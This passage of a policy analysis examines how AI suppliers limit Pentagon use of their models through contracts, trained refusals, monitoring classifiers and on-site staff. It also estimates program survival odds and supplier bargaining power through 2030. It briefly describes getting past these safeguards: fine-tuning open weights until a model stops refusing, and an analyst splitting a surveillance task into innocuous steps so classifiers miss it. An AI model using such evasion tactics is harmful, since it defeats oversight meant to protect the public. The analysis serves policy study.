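| Model trained to refuse | The supplier, or anyone who holds the weights | Probably weeks for a new version | Only if records of refusals reach it |
| Control over where the model runs | The supplier, or the Pentagon by moving the work | At once for filters, longer for a move | Possibly, if it can read the records |
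| Company staff on site | The Pentagon, by withdrawing access | About a day | Only of what staff see |

A contract ban can last as long as the contract, since the Pentagon cannot rewrite it alone. But both sides can agree to change it. OpenAI's surveillance terms were changed this way within three days, and a later amendment could weaken them just as fast. The larger weakness of a contract ban is that the supplier has to discover a breach before it can respond, for example by terminating the agreement, as OpenAI says it could.

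Anthropic depended on the Pentagon to respect its limits on military use and had no reliable way to find out whether it did. Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the limits were "purely contractual", that Anthropic could not enforce them technologically, and that it had no direct view of how the Pentagon used Claude. The version of Claude for national security customers gave each request a risk score, but Anthropic could not read the scores, and the software that produced them could not block anything. According to The Intercept, when Bloomberg asked Amodei whether Claude had played a part in an American strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know.

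Training a model to refuse certain requests limits its use even when nobody at the company is watching. Removing the refusals from a closed model requires the supplier's help, and Anthropic has to train a new version of Claude to change it because it cannot be patched like ordinary software. This method is much weaker for the open models that Nvidia and Reflection make, because anyone with a copy of a model's weights can train it further until it stops refusing.

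A model also accepts or refuses each request separately, and a request to match two tables can look the same whether the analyst is tracking suspected smugglers or political protesters. Models may also refuse legitimate requests, which is why a military would ask for minimal refusal rates. Given the D.C. Circuit's reasoning in the Anthropic case, relying on refusals may also give the Pentagon a legal argument against the supplier.

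OpenAI's control over where its models run lets it add classifiers, which Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* describes as small models that monitor a larger one and can block some of its actions. A classifier can look for patterns across many requests, which a single refusal cannot. OpenAI says its classifiers let it verify independently that nobody crosses its red lines. How much it can check on a classified network depends on who operates the servers and who may read the records. Cloud companies also ran Claude for the military, and Anthropic could see none of the Pentagon's prompts. The redacted "System Oversight" section may cover server operation and access to records for OpenAI.

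OpenAI also argues that cloud-only use rules out fully autonomous weapons, because they would need a model running on the weapon itself. This is true of a drone that has lost its connection. But a model in a data center can still be part of the decision to strike by picking a target and sending it to a weapon, and the Maven Smart System already does most of its work before anything is launched.

Placing staff on site is the only one of the four methods that can put a person where the military uses the system. OpenAI's contract lets the Pentagon send the company's engineers to "combatant commands, service components, and theatre components", and OpenAI says that cleared safety researchers will also be involved. The contract describes the engineers' job as helping the military install and use the system. The government grants their clearances and can end their access. An engineer who saw a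 breach could not describe classified details to colleagues without clearance, but could go to the Pentagon's inspector general or to Congress.

All four methods also leave an office free to switch suppliers. The Pentagon now has several, so an office that OpenAI's software blocks can try Grok or an open model instead. OpenAI asked the government to offer the same terms to every company, but there is no public evidence that the others received the March 2 language.

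### When the government or the meaning of "lawful" changes

OpenAI says that its contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today", so that later changes would not loosen the contract's limits. The published text only partly supports this. It gives a date for Directive 3000.09, January 25, 2023, but only in a sentence about testing. The restriction on autonomous weapons refers to "law, regulation, or Department policy" without a date. The surveillance clause lists FISA, the Fourth Amendment and Executive Order 12333, on intelligence work, without specifying which versions apply. Unpublished parts of the contract may specify this.

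A law's text can also stay the same while its interpretation changes, as happened with Section 215 and phone records. A supplier that agrees to "lawful" use accepts future interpretations, including secret ones, unless its contract lets it contest them. Google's contract appears instead to deny it a veto.

A new president could just as easily order a narrower reading. That would protect Americans under every supplier's contract, but the next administration could reverse it without asking the suppliers.

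If the Pentagon's lawyers change their minds, a model already in use will still refuse what it was trained to refuse until a newer version replaces it. A supplier's control over the servers doesn't depend on legal opinion either, but it may conflict with Trump's later memorandum against letting suppliers block or secretly alter AI in use. OpenAI claims full discretion over its safety software, including the right to update it, so the Pentagon could press for weaker rights at the next renewal.

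These terms may come up for renewal before the next presidential election. OpenAI's classified work extends a 2025 agreement that lasts two years, and Google's deal also amends an existing contract. Unless the Pentagon extends them, the terms signed in 2026 will probably run out in 2027, while Trump is still in office. The president who takes office in January 2029 will most likely inherit terms that have not yet been written.

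### An example: buying data about Americans

Suppose a Pentagon office buys phone location records from a data broker. The records contain device numbers, places and times, but no names. An analyst asks an AI model to find the devices that were at a protest, work out where each one is kept overnight, and match those addresses to names.

Existing law probably allows the purchase. Samir Jain, of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), told Fortune (2026) that buying large amounts of data and analyzing it with AI could amount to mass surveillance, and that current law does not restrict it. In 2018 the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a suspect's long-term location records from a phone company. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not think the ruling covered data it buys. ACLU and CDT's *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil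 Liberties Union* (2026), filed in support of Anthropic, argues that statutes also leave agencies free to buy what they would otherwise need a court order to get. The law might still limit the analyst, because military intelligence staff need an authorized purpose to collect information about Americans, and targeting people only because they protested would raise First Amendment problems.

If the analyst had an acceptable purpose, the result would depend on the supplier:

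- **xAI:** The public wording would allow the work.
- **Google:** The contract says its AI "should not" be used for mass surveillance without appropriate oversight. The Pentagon could answer that an analyst checks the results, and Google could not veto that judgment.
- **OpenAI, original terms:** The Pentagon could argue that monitoring with a defined purpose is not "unconstrained".
- **OpenAI, since March 2:** The contract forbids the work, because it names commercially acquired data and deliberate tracking.
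- **Anthropic, terms of 2025:** The ban on mass surveillance of Americans would probably apply, but Anthropic would not know that the analyst had broken it.

OpenAI's other safeguards might not catch the breach. The model would receive columns of numbers and coordinates, and an analyst could split the work into steps that each look harmless. A classifier might flag thousands of American home addresses, but that would help only if OpenAI's staff could see its alerts. Engineers posted to a combatant command would probably never meet an analyst in another office. If the system blocked the request, the analyst could take the same file to a model with looser terms.

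A change in the law would affect every supplier at once. If Congress barred agencies from buying this data without a warrant, as privacy groups want it to do when it renews Section 702, the analyst's request would no longer be a "lawful" use of any company's model, and even xAI's contract would exclude it. The Pentagon would still be the first to judge whether a particular purchase fell under the ban.

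## What the cases share, and how likely each part is to survive

Across the seven cases, governments usually kept the capability, often changed the supplier, and changed the terms most of all. The table lists the changes of president or prime minister that each purchase or rule has faced. Cases whose parts fared differently have more than one row.

| Case | Changes of government | Capability | Supplier | Terms | Cause of any break |
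|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-35, United States | 2001, 2009, 2017, 2021, 2025 | Kept | Lockheed kept since 2001 | Tougher on Lockheed over time | Pentagon bargaining over cost |
| F-35, Canada | 2015, 2025 | Kept, with older jets | Lockheed dropped in 2015, chosen again in 2022; 72 of 88 jets in doubt since 2025 | Competition replaced a direct purchase | Campaign promise in 2015; trade war and reliance on US industry in 2025 |
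| B-1 bomber | 1977, 1981 | Kept, with cruise missiles on older bombers | Rockwell dropped in 1977, back in 1982 | Production contracts ended in 1977 | New president preferred a cheaper system |
| Cloud computing | 2021, 2025 | Kept | Microsoft lost its exclusive award in 2021, then won a share | Four suppliers replaced one | Amazon's lawsuit |
| Phone records | 2009, 2017 | Ended in stages, 2015 to 2020 | Phone companies under court order | Narrowed in 2015 | Leak, court ruling, expiry dates, little proven use |
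| Section 702 | 2009, 2017, 2021, 2025 | Kept, though the law expired in June 2026 | Companies under legal orders | Narrowed a little in 2018 and 2024 | Disputes in Congress at an expiry date |
| Project Maven | 2021, 2025 | Kept and expanded | Google left in 2019; Palantir stayed | Google's limits left with Google | Google's staff protest |
| Official rules on military AI | 2017, 2021, 2025 | Not applicable | Not applicable | Weapons directive kept; Biden's order and memorandum revoked | New president |
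| Claude on classified networks | 2025 | Kept | Kept in 2025, removed in 2026 | Kept in 2025, rejected in 2026 | Dispute over terms |
| Other AI companies' terms | None yet | Untested | Untested | Untested | None yet |

The phone records program was the only capability that ended. Suppliers lost their place six times. A new leader caused two of these losses, Rockwell's in 1977 and Lockheed's in Canada in 2015, and a new House majority ended the F-35's second engine, built by General Electric and Rolls-Royce. Microsoft lost its place after a lawsuit, Google chose to leave, and Anthropic fell out with an administration that had bought its product seven months earlier. A forecast based only on handovers would therefore miss most of the ways a supplier can lose its place.

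Carter and Trudeau both dropped a supplier before their air forces had any of its new aircraft in service. No new leader in these cases removed a supplier whose product the military was already using. This pattern is useful for 2029, when the next president will find AI models in daily use, but it rests on few cases. Those cases are also famous because someone fought over them. Purchases that pass quietly from one president to the next make no news, so an estimate of how often purchases fail needs a sample that includes them.

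### Cancelled weapons programs

The best such sample covers 312 large American weapons programs that entered full development between fiscal years 1965 and 2009. David McNicol of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that does research for the Pentagon, studied them in *Influences on the Timing and Frequency of Cancellations and Truncations of Major* (2017). He classed a program as cancelled if it never produced complete units, or produced them only for testing.

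By that definition the government cancelled 58 of the 312 programs, or 19 percent. The average cancellation came 5.5 years after approval for full development, and half came within 4.8 years. Only one cancelled program, the C-27J cargo plane, had reached full-rate production. The timing of the B-1's cancellation in 1977 was therefore typical, and the F-35 is well past the stage at which most cancelled programs end. Joint programs like the F-35 had the highest cancellation rate, 26 percent, but the differences between groups could be due to chance.

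McNicol also attributed each cancellation to whoever started it, assigning 23 to the defense secretary's office, 21 to the armed services, ten to Congress and four to the White House. These figures are rough, because he assigned a case to the secretary's office when he found no evidence that someone else had started it. A service may also cancel a program itself because it expects Congress or the secretary to do so. Still, it seems rare for a president to personally cancel a weapon, as Carter did.

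Rising costs explain fewer cancellations than one might expect. Of 156 programs that the Pentagon completed, 43 cost at least 50 percent more per unit than planned, after adjusting for inflation. Of 25 cancelled programs with usable data, only ten had cost increases that large, and five were running below their planned cost. The figures for cancelled programs probably understate cost growth, since they miss any that was discovered just before cancellation. Still, many programs survive large cost increases, as the F-35 did after its cost breach in 2010.

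Budgets are a better predictor. *Evidence on the Effect of DoD Acquisition Policy and Process and Funding* (McNicol, Burns and Wu, 2015) covered 278 programs, most of them also in the 2017 sample, and counted 53 cancellations. The table gives its yearly averages, with changes of president added in the last column.

| Fiscal years | Defense funding | Cancellations | Average per year | New presidents |
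|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–1982 | Treated as stable or rising | 6 | 0.5 | Ford, Carter, Reagan |
| 1983–1985 | Stable or rising | 1 | 0.3 | None |
| 1986–1989 | Falling sharply | 9 | 2.3 | George H. W. Bush |
| 1990–1993 | Falling sharply | 13 | 3.3 | Clinton |
| 1994–2000 | Stable or rising | 3 | 0.4 | None |
| 2001–2008 | Stable or rising | 10 | 1.3 | George W. Bush |
| 2009–2012 | Falling sharply | 11 | 2.8 | Obama |

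The government cancelled 33 programs in the 12 years of sharp decline, or about 2.8 a year. In the other 31 years it cancelled 20, or about 0.6 a year. The presidency changed hands three times between 1970 and 1982, twice between parties, but only six programs were cancelled in that period. If new presidents commonly ended their predecessors' weapons programs, there should have been more.

This comparison is informal and cannot fully separate the effect of a new president from the effect of budgets. Robert Gates, who was defense secretary under both George W. Bush and Obama, ended at least four programs. He announced several cancellations in April 2009, less than three months after Obama took office and as the long rise in procurement spending was ending. The change of president may have made those decisions easier.

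McNicol's 2017 paper also examined whether the Pentagon's buying rules made a difference, grouping programs by which of five sets of rules applied when each won approval and by whether money was tight at the time. The government later cancelled 11 of the 27 programs approved in fiscal years 1987 to 1989, or 41 percent, compared with 12 to 15 percent for other groups approved in lean years.

He doubts that the rules were to blame. The end of the Cold War removed much of the reason for some of these programs, including SRAM II, a nuclear missile for bombers. The Pentagon was also approving about nine programs a year while its budget fell, compared with four to seven a year in other periods of tight budgets. By the end of fiscal year 1993, eight of the 11 had been cancelled. Other changes in the rules had no detectable effect on cancellations. A longer study, *Acquisition Policy, Cost Growth,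 and Cancellations of Major Defense Acquisition Programs* (McNicol, 2018), found that reforms in 1969 did reduce cost growth but later reforms reduced it no further.

Defense AI procurement could repeat what happened in the late 1980s. The Pentagon has been signing prototype agreements quickly, and if spending falls, some of them will still lack a budget line. Faster buying rules, such as Hegseth's, will probably not protect them.

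### Smaller purchases and lost money

Governments can also keep a program but buy less. For the 162 completed programs in McNicol's sample, the typical quantity bought was exactly what was planned when full development began. The average was 118 percent of the plan because purchases in a few programs were far larger, but in 24 programs they were less than half the planned quantity. The Air Force's F-22 fighter, for example, reached 29 percent of its planned number. The F-35's planned total has so far shrunk much less.

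Cuts to planned quantities followed a different pattern from cancellations. In the lean years from 1986 to 1994, 12 programs ended with less than three quarters of their planned quantity. McNicol calculated that chance alone would produce at least that many about 30 percent of the time. He suspects the timing hides part of the effect, since officials may decide on a cut years before the last unit arrives.

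Cancellation can waste a great deal of money. The Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments' *FY 2012 Defense Budget* (2011) lists 12 major programs that the Pentagon had ended since 2001, after spending about $46 billion, without putting any of them into service. Future Combat Systems, the Army's plan for a linked family of vehicles and sensors, accounts for $18.1 billion, the Comanche helicopter for $7.9 billion and the Crusader howitzer for $2.2 billion. The Center's *Army Spent Over $32 Billion On Canceled Programs Since 1995* reports that the Army alone had spent at least $32 billion since 1995 on 22 programs that it later cancelled.

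The 12 programs do not show how likely cancellation is, because the list leaves out every program that survived. They do support distinguishing a capability from the product that provides it, because in many of these cases the Pentagon had started a replacement or was about to.

### How often buyers stay with a supplier

Weapons programs rarely change suppliers midway, so they are little help in predicting what a government does when it still wants the capability and can buy it elsewhere. Federal mainframe purchases are a closer match. *Did Installed Base Give an Incumbent Any (Measurable) Advantages in Federal Computer* (Greenstein, 1990) covers the mainframes that federal offices bought between 1972 and 1983. Mainframes from different makers usually could not run one another's software, so an office that changed supplier had to convert its programs and retrain its staff.

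The economist Shane Greenstein first looked at how often offices with machines from only one company bought from that company again.

| Supplier already in the office | Next purchase from the same company |
|---|---|
| Honeywell | 84% |
| Univac | 73% |
| Burroughs | 60% |
| IBM | 56% |
| Control Data | 46% |

IBM's figure was surprising because surveys of private companies found that about 90 percent of IBM's customers stayed with it. Many officials blamed politics. Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat who later chaired the House committee that oversaw computer purchases, had a reputation for favoring IBM's rivals and delaying purchases from IBM.

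Greenstein tested this explanation with a statistical model of 559 purchases from the five companies. The model estimated each company's chance of winning from the office's existing equipment, the size and purpose of the new system, and the agency buying it. For most suppliers, already having a system in the office multiplied the odds of winning, relative to any rival, by about 17. (The estimated coefficient is 2.84, and e raised to that power is 17.)

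IBM had replaced its 1400 series with the 360 and 370 families, which could not easily run the old software. Being the existing supplier multiplied IBM's odds of being chosen by about seven in offices with a 360 or 370, but gave it no advantage in offices with only older IBM machines. Those offices faced a costly conversion whichever company they chose, so they had little reason to stay with IBM.

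The hostility of a powerful legislator therefore seems to have hurt IBM less than a break in its own product line, though Greenstein thinks both probably contributed. He also found that having a supplier's system reliably predicted an office's next choice, but the amount it had spent with that supplier did not. This fits GAO's view that money already spent is a poor reason to continue, and suggests that the switching cost was mostly a one-time expense for setting up software and training people.

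The model cannot show why offices stayed with the same company. An office may have done so to avoid a conversion or because it liked the machines, and the figures would be the same either way. The sample also leaves out offices that bought nothing and those that already mixed several suppliers.

Language models are easier to swap than mainframes were, so their makers should gain less from being the incumbent than Honeywell or Univac did. Palantir is in a stronger position, closer to IBM's in offices that relied on System/360 software. It could lose that position if it replaced its platform with one that forced every user to start again.

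A change of party can also redirect new work. *Politically Connected Boards of Directors and the Allocation of Procurement Contracts* (Goldman, Rocholl and So, 2013) examines the 1994 election, when Republicans took both chambers of Congress. Companies whose directors had Republican ties then won significantly more federal contracts, and those with Democratic ties won fewer. The presidency did not change hands, so a new majority in Congress was enough to shift the business. The study does not cover whether agencies ended contracts early, so it is more relevant to a supplier's next contract than to its current one. Democrats take over both chambers in January 2027, which makes 1994 a relevant precedent for companies close to the Trump administration.

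### Programs and orders after an election

Elections affect laws and presidential orders differently. *After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010) traced every federal domestic program created between 1971 and 2003. It found that Congress often ends or restructures programs, contrary to the common view that they last forever. Programs were at greater risk when the balance of the parties in Congress differed more from the balance at enactment.

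The study leaves out the military, but the mechanism may apply there too, because Congress also funds military programs. If so, legislative elections may matter as well as presidential ones. The F-35's second engine is consistent with this, since it survived two presidents who opposed it and ended after a new House majority arrived. A change in Congress threatens Maven less than it would a program that passed on a party-line vote, because Maven has grown under both parties.

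The main source on executive orders is Thrower (2017), *To Revoke or Not Revoke*, which used survival analysis to examine all the orders that presidents revoked between 1937 and 2013. Thrower found that how long an order lasts depends on both its own features and later changes in the political climate.

About three quarters of executive orders have never been revoked, but most orders deal with routine matters that no successor cares about, so a contested order is more likely to be revoked than the average order. Some revocations are just housekeeping. In 1986, a single Reagan order revoked more than 360 old orders that the White House described as obsolete or inactive.

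New presidents usually revoke a small number of their predecessors' orders. George W. Bush revoked 25 of Clinton's orders in his first year, Obama revoked nine of Bush's in 2009, and Trump revoked 11 of Obama's in 2017. But on January 20, 2025, Trump revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memorandums, including the order on AI, in one document. A prominent order that the other party dislikes is therefore far more likely to be revoked than the average order.

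An order can also outlast its author by creating supporters. *Persistent Unilateral Action* uses a mathematical model to show how a president acting alone can strengthen an interest group, which then weakens the opposition to the policy. Hegseth's order on "any lawful use" may partly work this way. Companies that accepted the clause gained classified work and have little reason to want Anthropic readmitted on easier terms. But some have said they share Anthropic's limits, and might welcome a change that applied to all companies.

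### Turning a share into a yearly rate

A figure such as "19 percent cancelled" is hard to apply to a particular date, because it covers programs of many ages. A yearly rate is easier to use. Suppose the government cancels a share c of its programs over L years, and that the risk is the same every year. Each year a program then has a chance h of ending, where

h = 1 − (1 − c)^(1/L)

and its chance of surviving t years is (1 − h)^t.

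Half of the 58 cancellations in McNicol's data came within 4.8 years of approval. That is 29 of 312 programs, so c is 0.093 and L is 4.8. The yearly rate h is 1 − 0.907^(1/4.8), or about 2 percent, and a program's chance of lasting four years is 0.98^4, or 92 percent.

McNicol uses a shortcut that gives answers similar to the longer formula's when rates are low. Of the 263 surviving programs in his sample, 43 bought less than three quarters of the planned quantity. He divides that share, 0.163, by the seven years in which he assumes a program can suffer such a cut, and gets 0.023 a year. The longer formula gives 0.025.

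The yearly cancellation rate can also vary with the budget. From 1965 to 2016, the government cancelled about 1.1 programs a year, averaging 2.3 in years when procurement funding fell and 0.7 in other years. If the number of programs at risk stayed roughly constant, the 2 percent rate rises to about 4.1 percent in years of falling funding and drops to about 1.2 percent in the rest.

The forecasts below are for January 20, 2030, one year after the next president takes office and about 3.1 years after early December 2026. The table shows the formula's results for 3.1 years and for ten years.

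| Conditions | Yearly cancellation rate | Chance of lasting 3.1 years | Chance of lasting 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling procurement budgets | 4.1% | 88% | 66% |
| Average for 1965–2016 | 2.0% | 94% | 82% |
| Other years | 1.2% | 96% | 89% |

Assuming a constant risk is a simplification. A weapon is safer once production is under way, and a supplier is at greater risk when its contract comes up for renewal. If the risk differs from year to year, the chance of survival is the product of the yearly chances. For example, a supplier with a 5 percent risk in each of two ordinary years and a 20 percent risk in a year with a handover would have a 72 percent chance of lasting all three (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.80).

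### How well the samples fit AI

The weapons figures may be too optimistic for AI agreements. McNicol counted only major programs that had passed a formal review and won approval for full development, which excluded 12 other cancelled programs. Most of the AI companies' agreements began as prototypes and have not reached that stage, and a sample of prototypes would probably show a higher cancellation rate.

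In other respects the figures are too pessimistic. Most cancelled weapons were still in development and had never reached the troops, whereas military staff already use language models on classified networks. Ending the 2025 agreements would also save little money, so an official trying to close a large budget gap would look elsewhere first. Each agreement had a ceiling of $200 million, while even in fiscal year 1994, after falling by about 65 percent in nine years, the Pentagon's procurement budget was about $65 billion in 2017 dollars.

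The mainframe figures describe offices that mostly relied on one company, so choosing a new supplier meant replacing the old one. The Pentagon now has agreements with eight companies and can add one without dropping another. This makes it easier for a company to keep some place on the network, but it also lets the Pentagon drop a company without losing the capability. Companies release new AI models every few months, so a supplier's lead may be much shorter than it was in the 1970s.

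None of these studies measured disputes over how a customer may use a product. Claude's removal has no counterpart in the weapons data, where purchases usually ended because of technical failure, changed threats or tight budgets. The studies are therefore the best guide to how often the government ends purchases in general, but the seven cases better show what might go wrong with an AI purchase.

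The cases exaggerate the danger in one way, since a cancelled bomber or a court fight draws attention. They also exaggerate durability, because the F-35 became famous partly for its size, and only a program that survived could grow so large. The size of each bias is unknown, so it is safest to start from the samples' rates and adjust them where the cases show a specific danger, such as a contract renewal or a public quarrel.

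### Forecasts for January 2030

Anyone should be able to check each forecast below on its resolution date, using a Pentagon policy, contract or budget document, a court record or a GAO report dated no more than six months earlier. If secrecy leaves no such evidence, the forecast is unresolved and should count as neither right nor wrong. The ranges are judgments that start from the calculations above.

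| Forecast for January 20, 2030 | True if | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| AI models are still on classified networks | Military staff can use at least one company's large language model on a network cleared for secret data or above | 97–99% |
| A given current model supplier is still there | One of OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, picked at random today, has an agreement in force under which military staff use its own models on such a network | 60–80% |
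| Palantir is still the integrator | Palantir, or a company that has bought it, is the main contractor for the Maven Smart System or its direct replacement, and at least six of the 11 combatant commands use it | 80–90% |
| The "any lawful use" clause is still standard | A Pentagon-wide policy in force requires the clause in new contracts for AI services, and any exception needs special approval | 50–75% |
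| Anthropic is still excluded | A designation or written order in force bars the Pentagon from using Anthropic's models in its national security systems | 15–35% |

**AI models on classified networks.** At the weapons rates, a single program would have an 88 to 96 percent chance of lasting until January 2030. The chance for AI models should be higher, because this forecast fails only if every company's models are removed. Neither party's leaders have proposed removing them, and the only capability that ended among the seven cases had shown little value. The main danger is a disaster that leads to a general ban, but even after a disaster, officials would probably suspend some uses and keep others, such as searching documents.

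The evidence is weakest for forecasting whether a given model supplier will last. Four companies won agreements with the Pentagon in mid-2025, and the government has since excluded one, Anthropic. By early December 2026, the four had spent a combined total of about 4.8 years under those agreements, counting Anthropic only until February. One exclusion in that time is a rate of about 21 percent a year, which would give a company slightly less than an even chance of lasting until January 2030. Because this rate rests on a single event, it could easily be several times too high or too low.

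Multiplying the middle repeat rate in Greenstein's mainframe table, 60 percent, by the 94 percent chance from the weapons data gives another estimate, 56 percent, for a supplier that faces one new competition. That is probably too low because several companies can now hold agreements at once. The three companies have also accepted the Pentagon's main condition, which Anthropic refused, so the next exclusion is less likely to follow the same path.

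A range of 60 to 80 percent allows for both arguments. The two-year agreements should come up for renewal in 2027, and any later terms could expire around the handover. If each of the three companies has a 70 percent chance of remaining and the outcomes are independent, there is a 34 percent chance that all three remain, so at least one would probably be gone. Departures caused by a merger, a business failure or a decision to stop military work would count, as would those caused by a dispute.

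**Palantir as integrator.** The ceiling on Palantir's current contract runs through 2029, so the new administration will probably have to extend or replace the contract in its first year. That makes Palantir's role less secure than if the government changed a year earlier, though the platform's status as a program of record should help.

Honeywell's repeat rate of 84 percent is a reasonable guide to a well-entrenched supplier's chance of winning the renewal. Multiplying it by the 94 percent chance from the weapons data gives 79 percent. Palantir's position is probably somewhat stronger than Honeywell's, since more than 100,000 people used its platform by September 2026. But a president from the other party might see the company as an ally of the last administration, and the 1994 election result suggests that such ties matter when agencies award new work. Even a hostile president would probably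 need more than a year to replace the platform, so Palantir could still be running the system in January 2030 after losing a competition.

**The "any lawful use" clause.** A defense secretary could withdraw Hegseth's order with a signature, but Trump's June 2026 memorandum would remain an obstacle until a president changed it. Suppose the policy has a 90 percent chance of lasting until January 2029 and each party has an even chance of winning the presidency. Suppose also that a Republican would have a 90 percent chance of keeping the policy through the first year, and a Democrat a 55 percent chance. The policy's chance of surviving through that year would then be 0.9 × (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.55), or about 65 percent.

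The figure for a Democratic president is the most doubtful of these. Democrats have written most of the proposed limits on military AI, but those limits would bind the government through statute or policy. A president could adopt them and keep the clause, because the clause allows only what is lawful. The forecast would then hold, although the military would have less freedom than today. The forecast would fail if the new administration let companies routinely write their own limits into contracts.

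**Anthropic's exclusion** could end before the election through a court ruling, a settlement or one of the yearly reviews of the designation. Given these possibilities, there is perhaps a 45 percent chance that it will still be in force when the next president takes office.

The chance that a successor keeps it through the first year is perhaps 70 percent for a Republican and 35 percent for a Democrat, partly because a new administration could easily undo it. With even odds between the parties, the average is 52.5 percent, which makes the overall estimate 0.45 × 0.525, or 24 percent. An early win for Anthropic in court would lower that estimate a great deal, and a final ruling for the Pentagon would raise it.

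Even without a ban, Anthropic would have to win back its place. The chance that military staff can use Claude on a classified network in January 2030 is probably between 35 and 50 percent, well below the 65 to 85 percent chance that no formal ban remains.

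## How much bargaining power an early red line gives

When Google set limits on its military work in 2018, Project Maven was small and other companies could take over. Anthropic was in a stronger position because, for more than a year, Claude was the only language model that the military could run on its classified networks, and Anthropic's limits were in the agreements from the start.

The case for setting red lines early rests on switching costs. Once a product is deeply built into the buyer's systems, the buyer may accept conditions it would refuse from a newcomer, because replacing the product would cost more than accepting them.

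Some research suggests that an existing supplier has bargaining power over a government. According to *Competitive Public Contracts* (2016), governments, especially state and local ones, can't credibly threaten a contractor that performs badly, because ending a contract is too expensive and politically damaging. Greenstein (1995), in *Sole-Sourcing versus Competitive Bidding*, found that long experience with an existing supplier was one factor in whether federal agencies held a competition for mainframe computers. The Pentagon also accepted Anthropic's limits in 2025, when it had no other approved model, but a year later it gave up Claude to get rid of those limits.

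### When a buyer does better to ignore switching costs

In the late 1970s, federal offices complained that GSA, which ran large computer purchases, picked winning bids without properly counting the cost of converting programs to run on another company's machines. GAO examined six purchases and concluded that counting these costs would have changed the winner in two. GSA then began estimating conversion costs before each purchase, and agencies typically added them to bids for incompatible machines.

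In *Switching Costs and Bidding Parity in Government Procurement of Computer Systems*, Cabral and Greenstein (1990) showed that the old practice may have saved money. They imagined two companies selling equally good computers, one at a high cost c_h and one at a low cost c_l. Every office already uses one company's machines, and a share m uses the high-cost company's. An office that changes company pays a switching cost s, which varies between offices and averages E(s).

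Suppose first that the government ignores switching costs and always takes the lowest bid. The low-cost company only has to beat its rival, so it bids just under c_h and wins every office. The offices that used the other company's machines must convert, so the average cost per office is

c_h + m × E(s)

Now suppose each office counts its own switching cost. The existing supplier can charge its rival's cost plus s before the office would leave. If s is larger than the gap between the companies' costs, even the high-cost company keeps its customers. The average cost per office becomes

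c_h + E(s) − m × K

K is the average across all offices of either the office's switching cost or the gap between the companies' costs, whichever is smaller. Comparing the two totals shows that the government saves money by ignoring switching costs whenever m is below E(s) / (E(s) + K).

In one of Cabral and Greenstein's examples, the companies' costs are 1.1 and 1, switching costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and half the offices use each company. Ignoring switching costs gives an average cost of 1.35 per office, and counting them in full gives 1.55. Ignoring them is cheaper unless more than 84 percent of offices use the high-cost company. The best policy here is to count 21.5 percent of the switching cost, which lowers the average to 1.21 because it avoids the most expensive switches but still keeps bids low.

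An existing supplier's power therefore depends on both the buyer's rules and the switching cost. If a buyer commits in advance to ignoring that cost, the supplier can't charge for it. But some offices will then have to make changes that are bad for them, and they will complain even if the government saves money overall. GSA also had trouble telling whether an office was exaggerating its costs. The Pentagon had a similar problem in March 2026, when users predicted that replacing Claude could take 18 months, more than twice as long as it actually took.

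A red line works like a higher price, since the buyer gives something up to get the product. Hegseth's January 2026 order resembles GSA's old practice. If every AI contract must include an "any lawful use" clause, no office can give up the clause to keep a model it likes. Bot Mutiny reports that the D.C. Circuit described the removal of Claude in similar terms, saying the Pentagon had chosen "a clean break" over the delay and expense of examining each contractor's use of Claude.

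Cabral and Greenstein's result does not show that the Pentagon chose well, though. Nearly every military user of a language model on classified networks relied on Claude in early 2026, and ignoring switching costs is most likely to lose money in that situation if Anthropic's terms made it the costlier supplier. But their calculation covers a single round of purchases, and the Pentagon expected to buy AI for years, so it had more to gain from showing suppliers that it would not pay to avoid a switch.

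### A test for one red line

A buyer that cares only about the purchase in front of it should accept a supplier's limit if

L < S + d × T

L is what the limit costs the buyer over the life of the contract. S is the one-time cost of switching, such as rewriting software and retraining staff. d is the monthly loss from doing without the product, and T is the number of months the buyer needs to install a replacement. The right-hand side is the cost of the most expensive limit the supplier can impose.

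The figures in this table are invented for illustration and are in millions of dollars.

| Situation | Switching cost (S) | Monthly loss (d) | Months to replace (T) | Most expensive limit the buyer would accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One approved supplier | 60 | 20 | 18 | 420 |
| One approved supplier, faster security approval | 60 | 20 | 6 | 180 |
| Four approved suppliers | 60 | 20 | 1 | 80 |
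| Four approved suppliers, shared software interface | 20 | 20 | 1 | 40 |

Suppose a limit would cost the buyer $100 million. The buyer would accept it from a sole supplier, even if replacements could be approved faster, but would refuse it if four companies were already approved. Most of the sole supplier's advantage in this example comes from the wait for a replacement. Faster approval shortens that wait, and approving rivals in advance nearly removes it. A shared interface saves less because it mainly reduces the one-time cost of switching, and staff still have to learn how the new model behaves.

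An early supplier has the most leverage before the buyer approves a rival, and Anthropic's had begun to shrink before the February deadline. Vetting Anthropic for secret work had taken 18 months. But by February 24, 2026, xAI had already signed up for classified work, and Hegseth told Amodei that day that the Pentagon had "many other vendors to choose from", according to Judge Lin's ruling in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

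The monthly loss can also be close to zero. Trump gave the Pentagon six months to phase Claude out, so the military could keep using it while installing its replacements. Without the monthly loss, the figure in the first row of the table falls from $420 million to $60 million.

Anthropic could have bargained harder by threatening to withdraw at once, if its contracts allowed that. But the threat would have supported the Pentagon's claim that the company was a danger to military operations, and any supplier of military software that made such a threat would face the same problem. Trump had also warned of "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help during the phase-out.

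### What the test leaves out

The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, it would lose little by accepting Anthropic's two limits, though its plans could change and an officer might hesitate over a borderline case. If there were a 10 percent chance that the limits would block something worth $300 million, L would be $30 million, and the buyer should accept the limits in every row of the table. The Pentagon refused them, so something else must have mattered.

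One possibility is that other companies could ask for their own limits if the Pentagon accepted Anthropic's. Suppose three of them each won a limit that also cost $30 million. Accepting Anthropic's limits would then cost $120 million, and the Pentagon should refuse once four companies have approval. A government may even pay more to remove a supplier than that supplier's limit would cost, if the removal deters others from asking for limits.

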